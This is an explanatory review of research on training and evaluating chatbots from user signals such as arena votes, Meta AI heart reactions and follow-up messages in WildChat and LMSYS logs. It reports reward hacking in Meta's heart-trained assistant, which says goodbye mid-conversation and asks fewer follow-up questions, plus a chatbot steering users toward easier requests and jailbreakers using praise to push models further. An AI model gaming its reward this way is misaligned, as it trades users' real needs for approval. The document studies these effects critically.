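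A second analysis tested whether people favor answers that take longer when they can watch the text appear. Slow answers are often long answers to difficult questions, so the researchers measured how much longer each answer took than was usual for that model and length. They also isolated delays caused by congestion, using how slow the same model was for other visitors on the same day. In votes between streamed answers, the researchers detected no benefit from slowness. When congestion doubled the wait, the estimated effect was between a loss of 5.4 points and a gain of 1.4, which rules out a large benefit but not a moderate penalty. By comparison, an answer twice as long won roughly 10 points more often.

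Longer waits made visitors less likely to ask a second question. Across 324,029 conversations, about 23 percent of visitors asked one, and a doubling of the wait reduced that by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of waits. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth. Votes don't measure this effect because they only compare the two answers. If both take two minutes, neither loses votes to the other for being slow, but the visitor may still leave.

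The researchers looked for the same pattern in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free ChatGPT service with timestamps for when each reply was created and received. Among 4.4 million replies, slower ones again made users less likely to continue. In the congestion estimate, a wait nearly three times as long lowered the chance of continuing by 1.8 percentage points from a base of 39 percent. The effect came mainly from later replies and the older GPT-3.5 models. For GPT-4-class models, the estimate had the opposite sign and was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

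### How well votes track correctness

Individual votes agree only moderately with expert judgement. *Search Arena* (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web, and three expert annotators judged 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with users 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers ran this check to show that users were not voting at random. They treat the votes as personal preferences and do not claim that the winning answer is correct.

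Surge AI, a company that sells data for training models, reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. If reviewers had only two options, the votes matched their judgments no better than random votes would have. The figure is less damning if they could also call a tie or reject both answers. Surge AI also has a commercial interest, because it runs a competing leaderboard with expert graders.

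Votes are more informative when added up over thousands of conversations. Zilinskas and colleagues compared compar:IA's ranking with tests that have right answers. On a scale where 1 would mean the same order, the correlation was 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, and 0.75 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Presentation influences votes, but correcting for formatting did not improve the match. It made the match slightly worse on all seven measures they tried, though by too little to rule out chance.

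Rankings can agree strongly across a whole list even when first place is unreliable. In February 2026, MIT News reported on researchers who looked for the votes that most influenced arena rankings. On one platform with more than 57,000 votes, removing two changed which model came first. On another, which used expert annotators and better prompts, they had to remove 83 of 2,575 votes to change the top model.

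## The heart reaction in Meta AI as a training reward

Meta has published how it turned heart reactions into a training reward, which OpenAI has not done for its thumbs ratings. Users of Meta AI, the company's general chatbot, can react to a message with a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these hearts, used it to train two new versions of the assistant, and compared both with a baseline on live users.

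About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Hearts are concentrated in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give one as they end a conversation. A user who asked for help with a letter to her landlord might therefore heart the assistant's closing "Good luck!" but not the letter.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the last point, they used logistic regression to relate a new user's rates of hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down on the first day to the odds that the user was active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for the number of prompts the user sent and images the user requested.

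The table gives the odds ratios, along with what each would mean if 30 percent of users normally came back (an invented figure).

| First-day signal, 10 percentage points higher | Odds of returning multiplied by | 30% retention becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

These associations don't show that a heart, or the reply that received it, makes users return. Someone who enjoys chatting with an AI will probably give more hearts and return more often, whatever the replies are like. Controlling for the number of prompts removes differences in how much people used the product on the first day, but not differences in why they used it. To learn whether better-liked replies make users return, a company has to vary the replies at random and measure retention. Meta did randomise in its later live test, but Han and colleagues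 published only the heart rates.

Ten percentage points is also a large difference, a hundred times the average heart rate. For a user who received ten replies on her first day, it is the difference between giving no hearts and giving one. Meta's most aggressive training raised the average rate by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the association were entirely causal and held evenly at every scale, a rise of that size would multiply the odds of returning by about 1.0002.

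Thumbs-down was associated with retention nearly as strongly as hearts were, but in the opposite direction, since 0.93 is almost exactly 1/1.08. Meta chose hearts partly because the researchers read the messages and found that hearted replies tended to be encouraging and positive. A reward model trained on thumbs-down would have learned more about failures and less about warmth.

### Training a model to predict hearts

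Han and colleagues collected a million examples from real conversations. Each contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest prompt, the assistant's reply and a label, which was 1 if the user gave a heart and 0 otherwise. A reply that delighted someone who never uses hearts therefore counts as a 0. A random sample of a million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers raised the share to 10 percent. This gave them 100,000 hearts to learn from but made the predicted probabilities too high. They must have drawn on roughly 100 million messages to find that many hearts.

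They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, with the cross-entropy loss and tested it on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. Given a random hearted message and a random unhearted one, the model scores the hearted one higher about 85 percent of the time. Scores correlated only weakly with reply length (0.10).

The 85 percent figure is limited evidence that the model can judge replies, because the two messages in each comparison come from different conversations. The model could get many of these comparisons right from the users' messages alone, for example when one user had just written "thank you so much" and the other had asked for a tax rate. To train an assistant, the model needs to rank several replies to the same prompt.

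Han and colleagues examined part of this problem in a separate experiment on a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic. They randomly discarded one response from each pair and labelled the other 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A model trained on these unpaired labels was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. So a developer can do without pairs when the labels are good. The experiment doesn't show whether hearts are good enough labels, because each of its labels came from an annotator who had compared two responses, while a missing heart usually means the user made no judgement.

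The replies that the heart model scored highly contained empathetic, emotional language and many farewells. The model was poor at telling factual replies from unfactual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone or style. It also gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left the data mostly unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward.

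### Forecasting hearts before a release

A reward model can also be used to evaluate new versions of a chatbot. Han and colleagues had ten past versions of Meta's assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the heart model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in its A/B test. With only ten versions, the strength of the correlation is uncertain, and a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta could use such a score to stop a release that is likely to reduce hearts, but Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

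None of the ten versions had trained directly on hearts, so the correlation shows only that the score predicts heart rates well for models that differ for other reasons. The prediction can fail once an assistant is trained to raise the score. It mostly held for Meta's two versions trained on hearts. In one, the average score rose by 18 percent and the live heart rate by 9.7 percent. In the other, the score rose by 33 percent and the heart rate by 28 percent. The score ranked the two versions correctly but overstated both gains.

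### Three versions of the assistant

Han and colleagues trained the assistant, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three reward models: the heart model, a helpfulness model trained on annotators' preference pairs, and a safety model that penalises harmful replies. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

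At each step the researchers trained the assistant on the highest-scoring of its four replies to a prompt, with the usual penalty for drift. Each reward model had its own prompts, so the heart model scored replies to prompts from real users, and the safety model scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harm. The helpfulness model therefore could not lower the score of a reply that ended a casual chat too early.

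Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Live heart rate against baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

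Heart reactions increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness loss as 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The score differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the gap were the same on every prompt, an annotator would prefer the baseline to the moderate version about 52 percent of the time and to the aggressive version about 56 percent. The loss per reply is modest, but it affects every kind of request, including those where nobody gives hearts.

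The effect on refusals is less clear. A reward that marks down refusals should make the assistant refuse less, whether or not refusing is right. The moderate version fits this, with more safety violations and fewer false refusals. The aggressive version put three times as much weight on hearts, yet its false refusal rate was nearly at the baseline. Han and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates, and differences of about one point may be noise. The paper's summary, that hearts rose by up to 28 percent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", describes the aggressive version too favorably.

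### Saying goodbye for a heart

Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart in the training data. Users gave hearts at the end of conversations that had gone well, when the assistant was usually saying goodbye. The heart model learned this link, so the assistant could earn a higher reward by saying goodbye at any point, without making the conversation better.

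In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the assistant partway through a conversation. The baseline greets her back and asks how it can help, while the version trained on hearts replies that it was nice chatting and wishes her a wonderful day. In another example, a user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. When a user said her day was going badly, the reply the heart model scored higher left out the question "What's on your mind?" and offered a list of resources.

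Selecting among several replies can quickly make a rare habit more common. If 0.72 percent of replies contain "bye" and the assistant writes four, there is about a 2.8 percent chance that at least one contains it. If a reward model always preferred the farewell, about 2.8 percent of the selected replies would contain it after a single round. The aggressive version matches this rate only by coincidence, since its training took about 10,000 steps and included other rewards, but the calculation shows how little a reward model has to favour a phrase before users notice it.

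Han and colleagues classify the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking because it did not repeat its farewells. But its rate of "bye" nearly tripled, and like the aggressive version, it asked half as many follow-up questions. The farewells explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If the aggressive version added farewells to 2.1 percent of its replies, and each of those replies was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart, the heart rate would rise by about 2 percent. Most of the 28 percent increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone.

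### One user, many prompts

To test whether the gains could be luck, Han and colleagues compared the versions as if each had received exactly a million prompts. The baseline got about 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version about 1,280. When rare events are independent, their count typically varies by about its square root, so the difference between two counts varies by

√(1,000 + 1,280) ≈ 48

The observed difference of 280 hearts is 5.9 times this standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 times in a billion. The 95 percent interval for the gain is 19 to 37 percent. For the moderate version, the difference is 97 hearts with a standard error of 46, or 2.1 standard errors. The p-value is 0.034, and the interval runs from under 1 percent to 19 percent.

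The calculation treats each prompt as an independent draw, but Meta assigned users to versions, not prompts, and one user sends many prompts. Someone who likes giving hearts may give five in an evening, all in the same arm of the test. The million prompts therefore contain less information than prompts from a million separate users would, and the real uncertainty is larger than calculated.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, explain the problem as a mismatch between the unit a company randomises (a user) and the unit it analyses (here, a prompt). If every user sends m prompts, and ρ measures how alike one user's outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the variance grows by a factor of

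1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose each user sends ten prompts, and one user in a hundred gives hearts to a tenth of the replies they get, while the rest never give any. The overall heart rate is then 0.1 percent, as at Meta, and ρ is about 0.10. The variance grows by a factor of 1.9 and the standard error by 1.38. The aggressive version's gain is still 4.3 standard errors from zero, but the moderate version's falls to 1.5, which most companies would treat as inconclusive. With ten prompts per user, the moderate result is no longer significant once ρ exceeds 0.02, while the aggressive result would stay significant at almost any plausible value.

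Users also send very different numbers of prompts, which adds variance that the simple formula leaves out. In a simulation by Deng and colleagues with clusters of different sizes, the naive standard error was 0.00522, while the true one was 0.00895. Counting hearts and prompts for each user and calculating the uncertainty from how users differ corrects this. In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Meta researchers Bakshy and Eckles (2013) used Facebook data on ads, search results and News Feed posts to build experiments in which the treatment had no effect on average, then counted how often the analysis found one anyway. Allowing for the dependence within each user was often enough to bring these false alarms down to a reasonable rate.

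### How many prompts a rare signal needs

A company can work out in advance how large a test must be. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule of thumb for the number of observations in each arm:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The 16 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a yes-or-no signal with base rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is close to p when the signal is rare. If L is the relative gain, so that δ = pL, the rule becomes

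n ≈ 16 / (p × L²)

| Gain to detect | Prompts per arm, heart rate 0.1% | Prompts per arm, a signal at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,400,000 | 640,000 |
| 10% | 1,600,000 | 160,000 |
| 28% | 204,000 | 20,400 |

Multiplying n by p shows that detecting a 10 percent gain takes about 1,600 hearts in the baseline arm, however rare hearts are. If hearts are rarer, collecting that many just takes longer. Meta's test had 1,000 hearts in that arm. If the moderate version's true gain was 9.7 percent, a test of that size would have found it significant only about 56 percent of the time, even if the prompts were independent.

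These totals rise when observations from the same user depend on each other. In one real test that Zhou and colleagues planned at Apple, the required sample was one week of data under the standard formula and four weeks under the formula corrected for this dependence.

### Hearts per prompt or hearts per user

Meta's measure divides hearts by prompts, so it can rise when a new version ends conversations earlier, even if users give no more hearts. Suppose 100,000 users send ten prompts each and give 1,000 hearts, a rate of 0.1 percent. If the new version's farewells lead the same users to stop after eight prompts, and they still give 1,000 hearts, the rate rises to 0.125 percent, a gain of 25 percent. Han and colleagues do not report how many prompts each user sent, so we cannot tell how much of the 28 percent arose this way. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing whether sessions per user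 have changed, and suggest a count per user as the main measure if they have, which for Meta would have been hearts per user.

Users can change what they write as well as how much. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how a chatbot can raise its own success rate by steering users towards easier requests, and advises companies to compare versions separately on each important kind of prompt. Han and colleagues split their results by use and found that emotional conversations gained most. But they still divided hearts by prompts within each category, so their results would not show whether conversations had become shorter.

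To curb the farewells, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness model also scores the reply highly. They expect this to still allow goodbyes when the user really is finishing, but they did not test it. In practice, they kept the weight on hearts low. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried hearts among several signals in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's later work on AI characters, and decided against using such signals as a direct reward.

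A different remedy is to predict many reactions at once, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. In simulated conversations, rewarding only users' agreement produced 95 percent of the gain in predicted retention that came from rewarding their full mix of 26 signals. But with rewards of this kind, the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to people confiding less. Rewarding predicted retention directly produced less than half the gain of the full mix, because the predictions barely differed between candidate replies. A version trained on the mix then raised retention in an A/B test with real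 users.

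## Follow-up messages as feedback in WildChat and LMSYS logs

Users give a heart to only about one in a thousand Meta AI replies, but they often write another message, and some of those messages contain a judgement of the previous answer. If the user with the landlord letter writes "too formal, and you forgot the date", the developer learns more than from a thumbs-down. Some developers use only the length or sentiment of such a message. Others try to work out what it implies about the previous answer, mostly using two public logs of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS.

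LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that people had with 25 language models on the Chatbot Arena site. Liu and colleagues point out that visitors came there to evaluate models, so the conversations are short and include many edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Only about a third of them include a follow-up message from the user.

WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their conversations. People mostly used it for everyday tasks, and their conversations are longer and their instructions more complex than those in the LMSYS logs. Neither log is a random sample of chatbot users. WildChat's users were willing to give up some privacy for free access, and visitors to the LMSYS arena may judge an answer as testers rather than as people who need it.

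### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in follow-up messages into five kinds. One author read the first 300 multi-turn LMSYS conversations, excluded those that were non-English or offensive, and marked the feedback in the remaining 223.

| Kind | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The user repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
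| The user points out an error and corrects it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| The user points out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| The user asks for something the answer lacked | "Can you provide a code solution for this?" | 24 |
| The user praises or thanks the assistant | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The 101 cases came from 77 conversations, about a third of the sample. Only nine of the cases were praise, perhaps because correcting the chatbot, unlike thanking it, helps the user get a better answer.

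Different kinds of follow-up message are useful for different things. A correction gives the developer the missing information. A rephrased request can yield a preference pair if the new wording gets a better answer than the old one. A bare "that's incorrect" marks a bad answer without explaining what a good one would look like. But messages of different kinds can differ by only one word, as with "Actually, I wanted..." and "No, I wanted..."

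Users may complain more to newer models. In a random sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, earlier annotators found 11 cases of feedback, less than half the rate in LMSYS, although they also marked 48 errors that users could have complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think people expect more of newer models and talk to them more naturally. One old dataset is weak evidence for a trend, because its users and setting were also different.

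### Does one follow-up in five contain feedback, or most of them?

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat and used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort them by the user's attitude to the previous answer. The model labelled about 82 percent neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages.

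Much of the gap comes from the instructions. Peng and colleagues told their model to rely on strong, explicit evidence and to treat a follow-up question without clear cues, such as "How does this apply to Y?", as neutral. Liu and colleagues used the five kinds, which count a request for something the answer should have contained as negative feedback. They read "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step" as praise followed by a complaint, while a stricter reader would take the second half as a request to go on. Rephrasings and requests for clarification, which are milder messages of this sort, make up 61 of the 101 cases in the LMSYS sample.

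The choice of conversations also affects the measured rate of feedback. Liu and colleagues found feedback in 106 of 148 LMSYS follow-ups (72 percent), but a high rate was certain because they used only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The original sample also included 146 conversations without feedback, each with at least one follow-up. Adding those back lowers the share to at most 36 percent. Leaving out rephrasings and requests for clarification as well lowers it to at most 14 percent, close to the 18 percent that Peng and colleagues found in WildChat.

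| Follow-ups | What counts as feedback | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 223 conversations | stated criticism or praise | at most 14% |
| WildChat, 10,000 messages | stated criticism or praise | 18% |
| LMSYS, 223 conversations | all five kinds | at most 36% |
| LMSYS, 74 conversations already known to contain feedback | all five kinds | 72% |
| WildChat, 34 random conversations | all five kinds | 92% |

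The 92 percent in the last row is harder to explain. Peng and colleagues read 200 of their labelled messages and found that 14 percent of the neutral ones were questions about the previous answer. Counting those as feedback would raise the share of feedback in their data only from 18 to about 30 percent. The hand-labelled WildChat sample has 34 conversations, and nearly half of its follow-ups are the user's fifth message or later, so a few long conversations can dominate it.

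The tables in Liu and colleagues' paper are also inconsistent about how many of the hand-labelled messages contained feedback. The results for a yes-or-no detector imply that at least 67 percent did. For a detector that chooses between positive, negative and none, the averages weighted by label frequency are possible only if about 75 percent contained none. "More than half" is therefore an unreliable estimate. Peng and colleagues may instead have undercounted feedback, because they removed user queries of fewer than five words. If they applied that rule to follow-ups, they removed most bare thank-yous.

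Automatic counts of conversations that contain feedback vary in the same way. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to look for satisfied and dissatisfied messages in 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447, so at most 12.8 percent contained either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' detector, which looked for all five kinds of feedback, found some in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in the same log.

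### How reliable the labels are

Annotators agree fairly well on what counts as feedback. In Liu and colleagues' study, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained any feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on the exact kind. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report 0.65 on whether a message contained feedback. These values are far above the 0.20 in the ChatGPT study, whose annotators did not see the assistant's replies.

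Automatic detection is much worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral, a description of the five kinds and compared its output with the hand-marked conversations. Mixtral flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched one of the 101 that the annotator had marked. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that were right) was 43 percent, and its recall (the share of marked passages it found) was 58 percent. It chose the right kind for only 38 of the 58 matches, though it never mistook praise for a complaint.

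Some of the false alarms are debatable. One user asked an assistant how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector classified this as a request for clarification, and the annotator labeled it a new question. When the researchers gave Mixtral a looser prompt, asking it to find any text that showed how satisfied the user was, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the annotator's. Many were the user's opening request, written before the assistant had answered.

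The detector extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from the whole LMSYS log. If its precision stayed at 43 percent, a human annotator would have marked about 75,000 of them as feedback. Liu and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini with a longer prompt that included worked examples. When it labeled every message in a conversation, its precision was 61 percent and its recall 36 percent. With the older prompt, the same model had a precision of 76 percent and a recall of 27 percent.

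GPT-4o did better with the 18 criteria that Shi and colleagues used, nine for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction. Its kappa with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement among the experts. An earlier team had derived the criteria from conversations that users rated thumbs up or down, so the criteria partly reflect the habits of people who leave such ratings.

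A thank-you can be a bad training label even when it is detected correctly. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones in both logs, and in LMSYS they were also less specific and less realistic. Many came from users who were jailbreaking the model, that is, getting it to produce something its developer had trained it to refuse. These users praised the model to encourage it to go further. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore train the model to comply with such requests.

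### Imitating praised answers

The simplest use of follow-ups is to train a model to imitate the answers that users praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small language models on 8,448 such answers. A human annotator, who did not know which version wrote which answer, preferred the trained versions in 69, 81.5 and 77 percent of comparisons.

Those models had never learned to chat, so almost any conversation would have helped them. When the largest, Mistral-7B, was trained on random LMSYS answers, it beat the untrained model 75 percent of the time, with GPT-4 as judge. Training on the same number of praised answers raised this to 78 percent, so the praise itself added about three points. Adding complaints with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, raised the figure to 79 percent.

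Liu and colleagues tried KTO on several models, including Vicuna-7B, which was already trained to chat. With feedback from LMSYS, Vicuna-7B's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, stayed at 6.09 out of 10. Its score on WildBench, a harder test made from real users' requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral-7B started with much lower scores and mostly improved.

### Preference pairs from complaints

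Shi and colleagues turned complaints into preference pairs. In one of their examples, a user asks how to structure and write a piece of literature, then asks for a version that is more precise and "not too elementary". GPT-4o summarises this as a preference for precise answers that are not too basic. The answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one. To produce the preferred answer, GPT-4o responds to the same prompt with the summary and a request for a safe response in its instructions.

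The method gave 20,281 pairs. No user saw the preferred answers, so the "preference" is GPT-4o's interpretation of what a dissatisfied user would have liked. In a second, on-policy version, the model being trained writes both answers, one with the summary and one without. The researchers kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o judged that the answer written with the summary fitted it better.

They trained three small chat models on these pairs, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For comparison, they used prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with no user feedback, and had GPT-4o choose the better answer. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test that uses GPT-4 to compare answers with those of a reference model and corrects for length.

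| Model | Before training | GPT-4o's answers: UltraFeedback | GPT-4o's answers: user complaints | Own answers: UltraFeedback | Own answers: user complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 42.6 |

Training on either source raised the scores, and the source without user feedback was enough to produce most of the gain. Models trained on the source with complaints scored 1.3 to 4.3 points higher in five of the six comparisons and 1.2 points lower in the other. The complaints may not explain this difference, because the two sources also use different prompts, and those built from WildChat are real conversations several times as long.

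Shi and colleagues also tested the models on 540 held-out tasks that had left real users dissatisfied. The Llama 3 trained on complaints beat the one trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5 percent of comparisons and lost in 38.8 percent. When the judge, GPT-4o, also saw a summary of what the user had wanted, the complaint-trained model won 50.8 percent and lost 38.0 percent. Giving the judge this summary somewhat favours the method, since GPT-4o had written the training answers from summaries of the same kind. In a separate check, GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 57 percent of comparisons, and the humans agreed with each other on 63 percent.

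Peng and colleagues place one other paper in this family, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) by Jin, Xu and colleagues, which also uses negative feedback to rewrite answers and build pairs. They object that such methods learn only from a fixed set of complaints and, unlike a reward model, cannot score answers to new prompts.

### A reward model from follow-ups

Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b sort WildChat follow-ups into five levels. They dropped the neutral level and gave the others a label y, with 1 for rejection, 2 for correction of an error, 3 for positive engagement (such as an interested further question) and 4 for clear satisfaction. This left 186,000 labelled answers.

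They trained the model with ordinal regression, which extends the cross-entropy loss to ordered labels. The model gives three probabilities, that y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss adds up the three cross-entropies, and the reward is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Suppose the model gives the three statements about the landlord letter probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, for a reward of 2.4. If the user then points out the missing date, y is 2, so only the first statement is true, and the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.9, about 0.72. If the user had instead written "perfect, thanks", y would be 4 and the loss −ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 − ln 0.1, about 3.32. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward has a fixed scale, so a reward of 2 means the same for a letter as for a recipe. In a test on 948 held-out WildChat answers, the rewards separated well-received from badly received answers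 better than conventional reward models did.

Results on public tests of reward models are mixed. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may be longer or better formatted, the larger version picked the better answer 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for the best rival. On the older RewardBench, it scored 86.0, compared with 95.1 for the leader.

Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train a version of Llama 3.1. At each step the assistant wrote eight answers to a prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The same procedure with ArmoRM, a reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs, reached 60.4. Pairs built from answers collected before training raised the average only to 58.6. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the assistant having moved away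 from its earlier answers.

Not all the labels come from users. If a follow-up was unclear, the prompt allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the answer itself and label a good one as positive engagement and a bad one as a rejection. The researchers also relabelled 12,310 neutral messages as positive because they resembled a neighbouring message in which the user was pleased. This enlarged the positive group by 29 percent, to about 55,000 of the 186,000 labels. The training data has fewer than three negative follow-ups for each positive one, compared with 17 in the strict count. Much of what the model learned about good answers therefore probably comes from gpt-oss-120b.

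If a user asks for something dangerous and then complains that the assistant refused, the complaint marks a correct answer as bad. Liu and colleagues found that refusals make up under 3 percent of answers in either log and are no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Peng and colleagues found and fixed only 572 of these wrong labels, about 0.3 percent of the data. The fix still raised the share of test cases in which the smaller reward model preferred a correct refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 percent. On harmless requests, however, it lowered the model's preference for a helpful answer over a refusal from 97.0 to 72.0 percent.

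### Rewriting the answer to fit the complaint

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps, beyond the fact that the user complained. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers from either the user's original request alone or the request, the disappointing answer and the complaint. They then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each setting. As a control, they had GPT-4o-mini answer requests from random conversations.

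The table shows the results with WildChat conversations. The WildBench scale includes negative scores.

| Source of the new answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

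Training with the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions of MT-Bench but the worst of the three trained versions on WildBench. The WildBench pattern also held with LMSYS conversations. Training on requests that had led to complaints did no better on WildBench than training on randomly chosen requests, so complaints did not identify the most useful requests to train on. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a better model, which requires no user feedback.

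Scores from a separate reward model suggest why. For the LMSYS conversations, it scored the answer written with the complaint in view above the one written without it in only 19 percent of cases when given just the original request, and in 48 percent when also given the complaint. The rewritten answer fits what the user eventually asked for, which may be more than the first message contained. If the user who wanted a letter to her landlord had complained that it left out her broken boiler, training a model to answer "write to my landlord" with a letter about a boiler would teach it to make up details. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes can make it follow clear, detailed instructions less closely.

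### Self-distillation

The newest of these methods needs no detector, no stronger model and no separate reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the fact that a chatbot often does better once it has read the user's complaint. They show the model the conversation again, this time with the user's next message included and an instruction to let it guide the answer. They don't ask for a new answer. They measure how the extra message changes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the old one:

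advantage = ln [ P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation) ]

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. The model is thus trained to respond as it would if it had already read the follow-up.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she asked for YES or NO only. Suppose the model gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.60 without the objection in its prompt and 0.06 with it. The comma's advantage is ln(0.06/0.60), or −2.30, so training makes it much less likely. A thumbs-down on the same reply would have penalised the correct "YES" along with the rest.

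The method also reduces the problem of neutral messages. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an unrelated arithmetic question after receiving an email draft, so the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing. Because the method treats feedback as a matter of degree, it doesn't require deciding whether 18 or 90 percent of follow-ups qualify.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, on about 14,000 of the conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected, and again on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

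| Test | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
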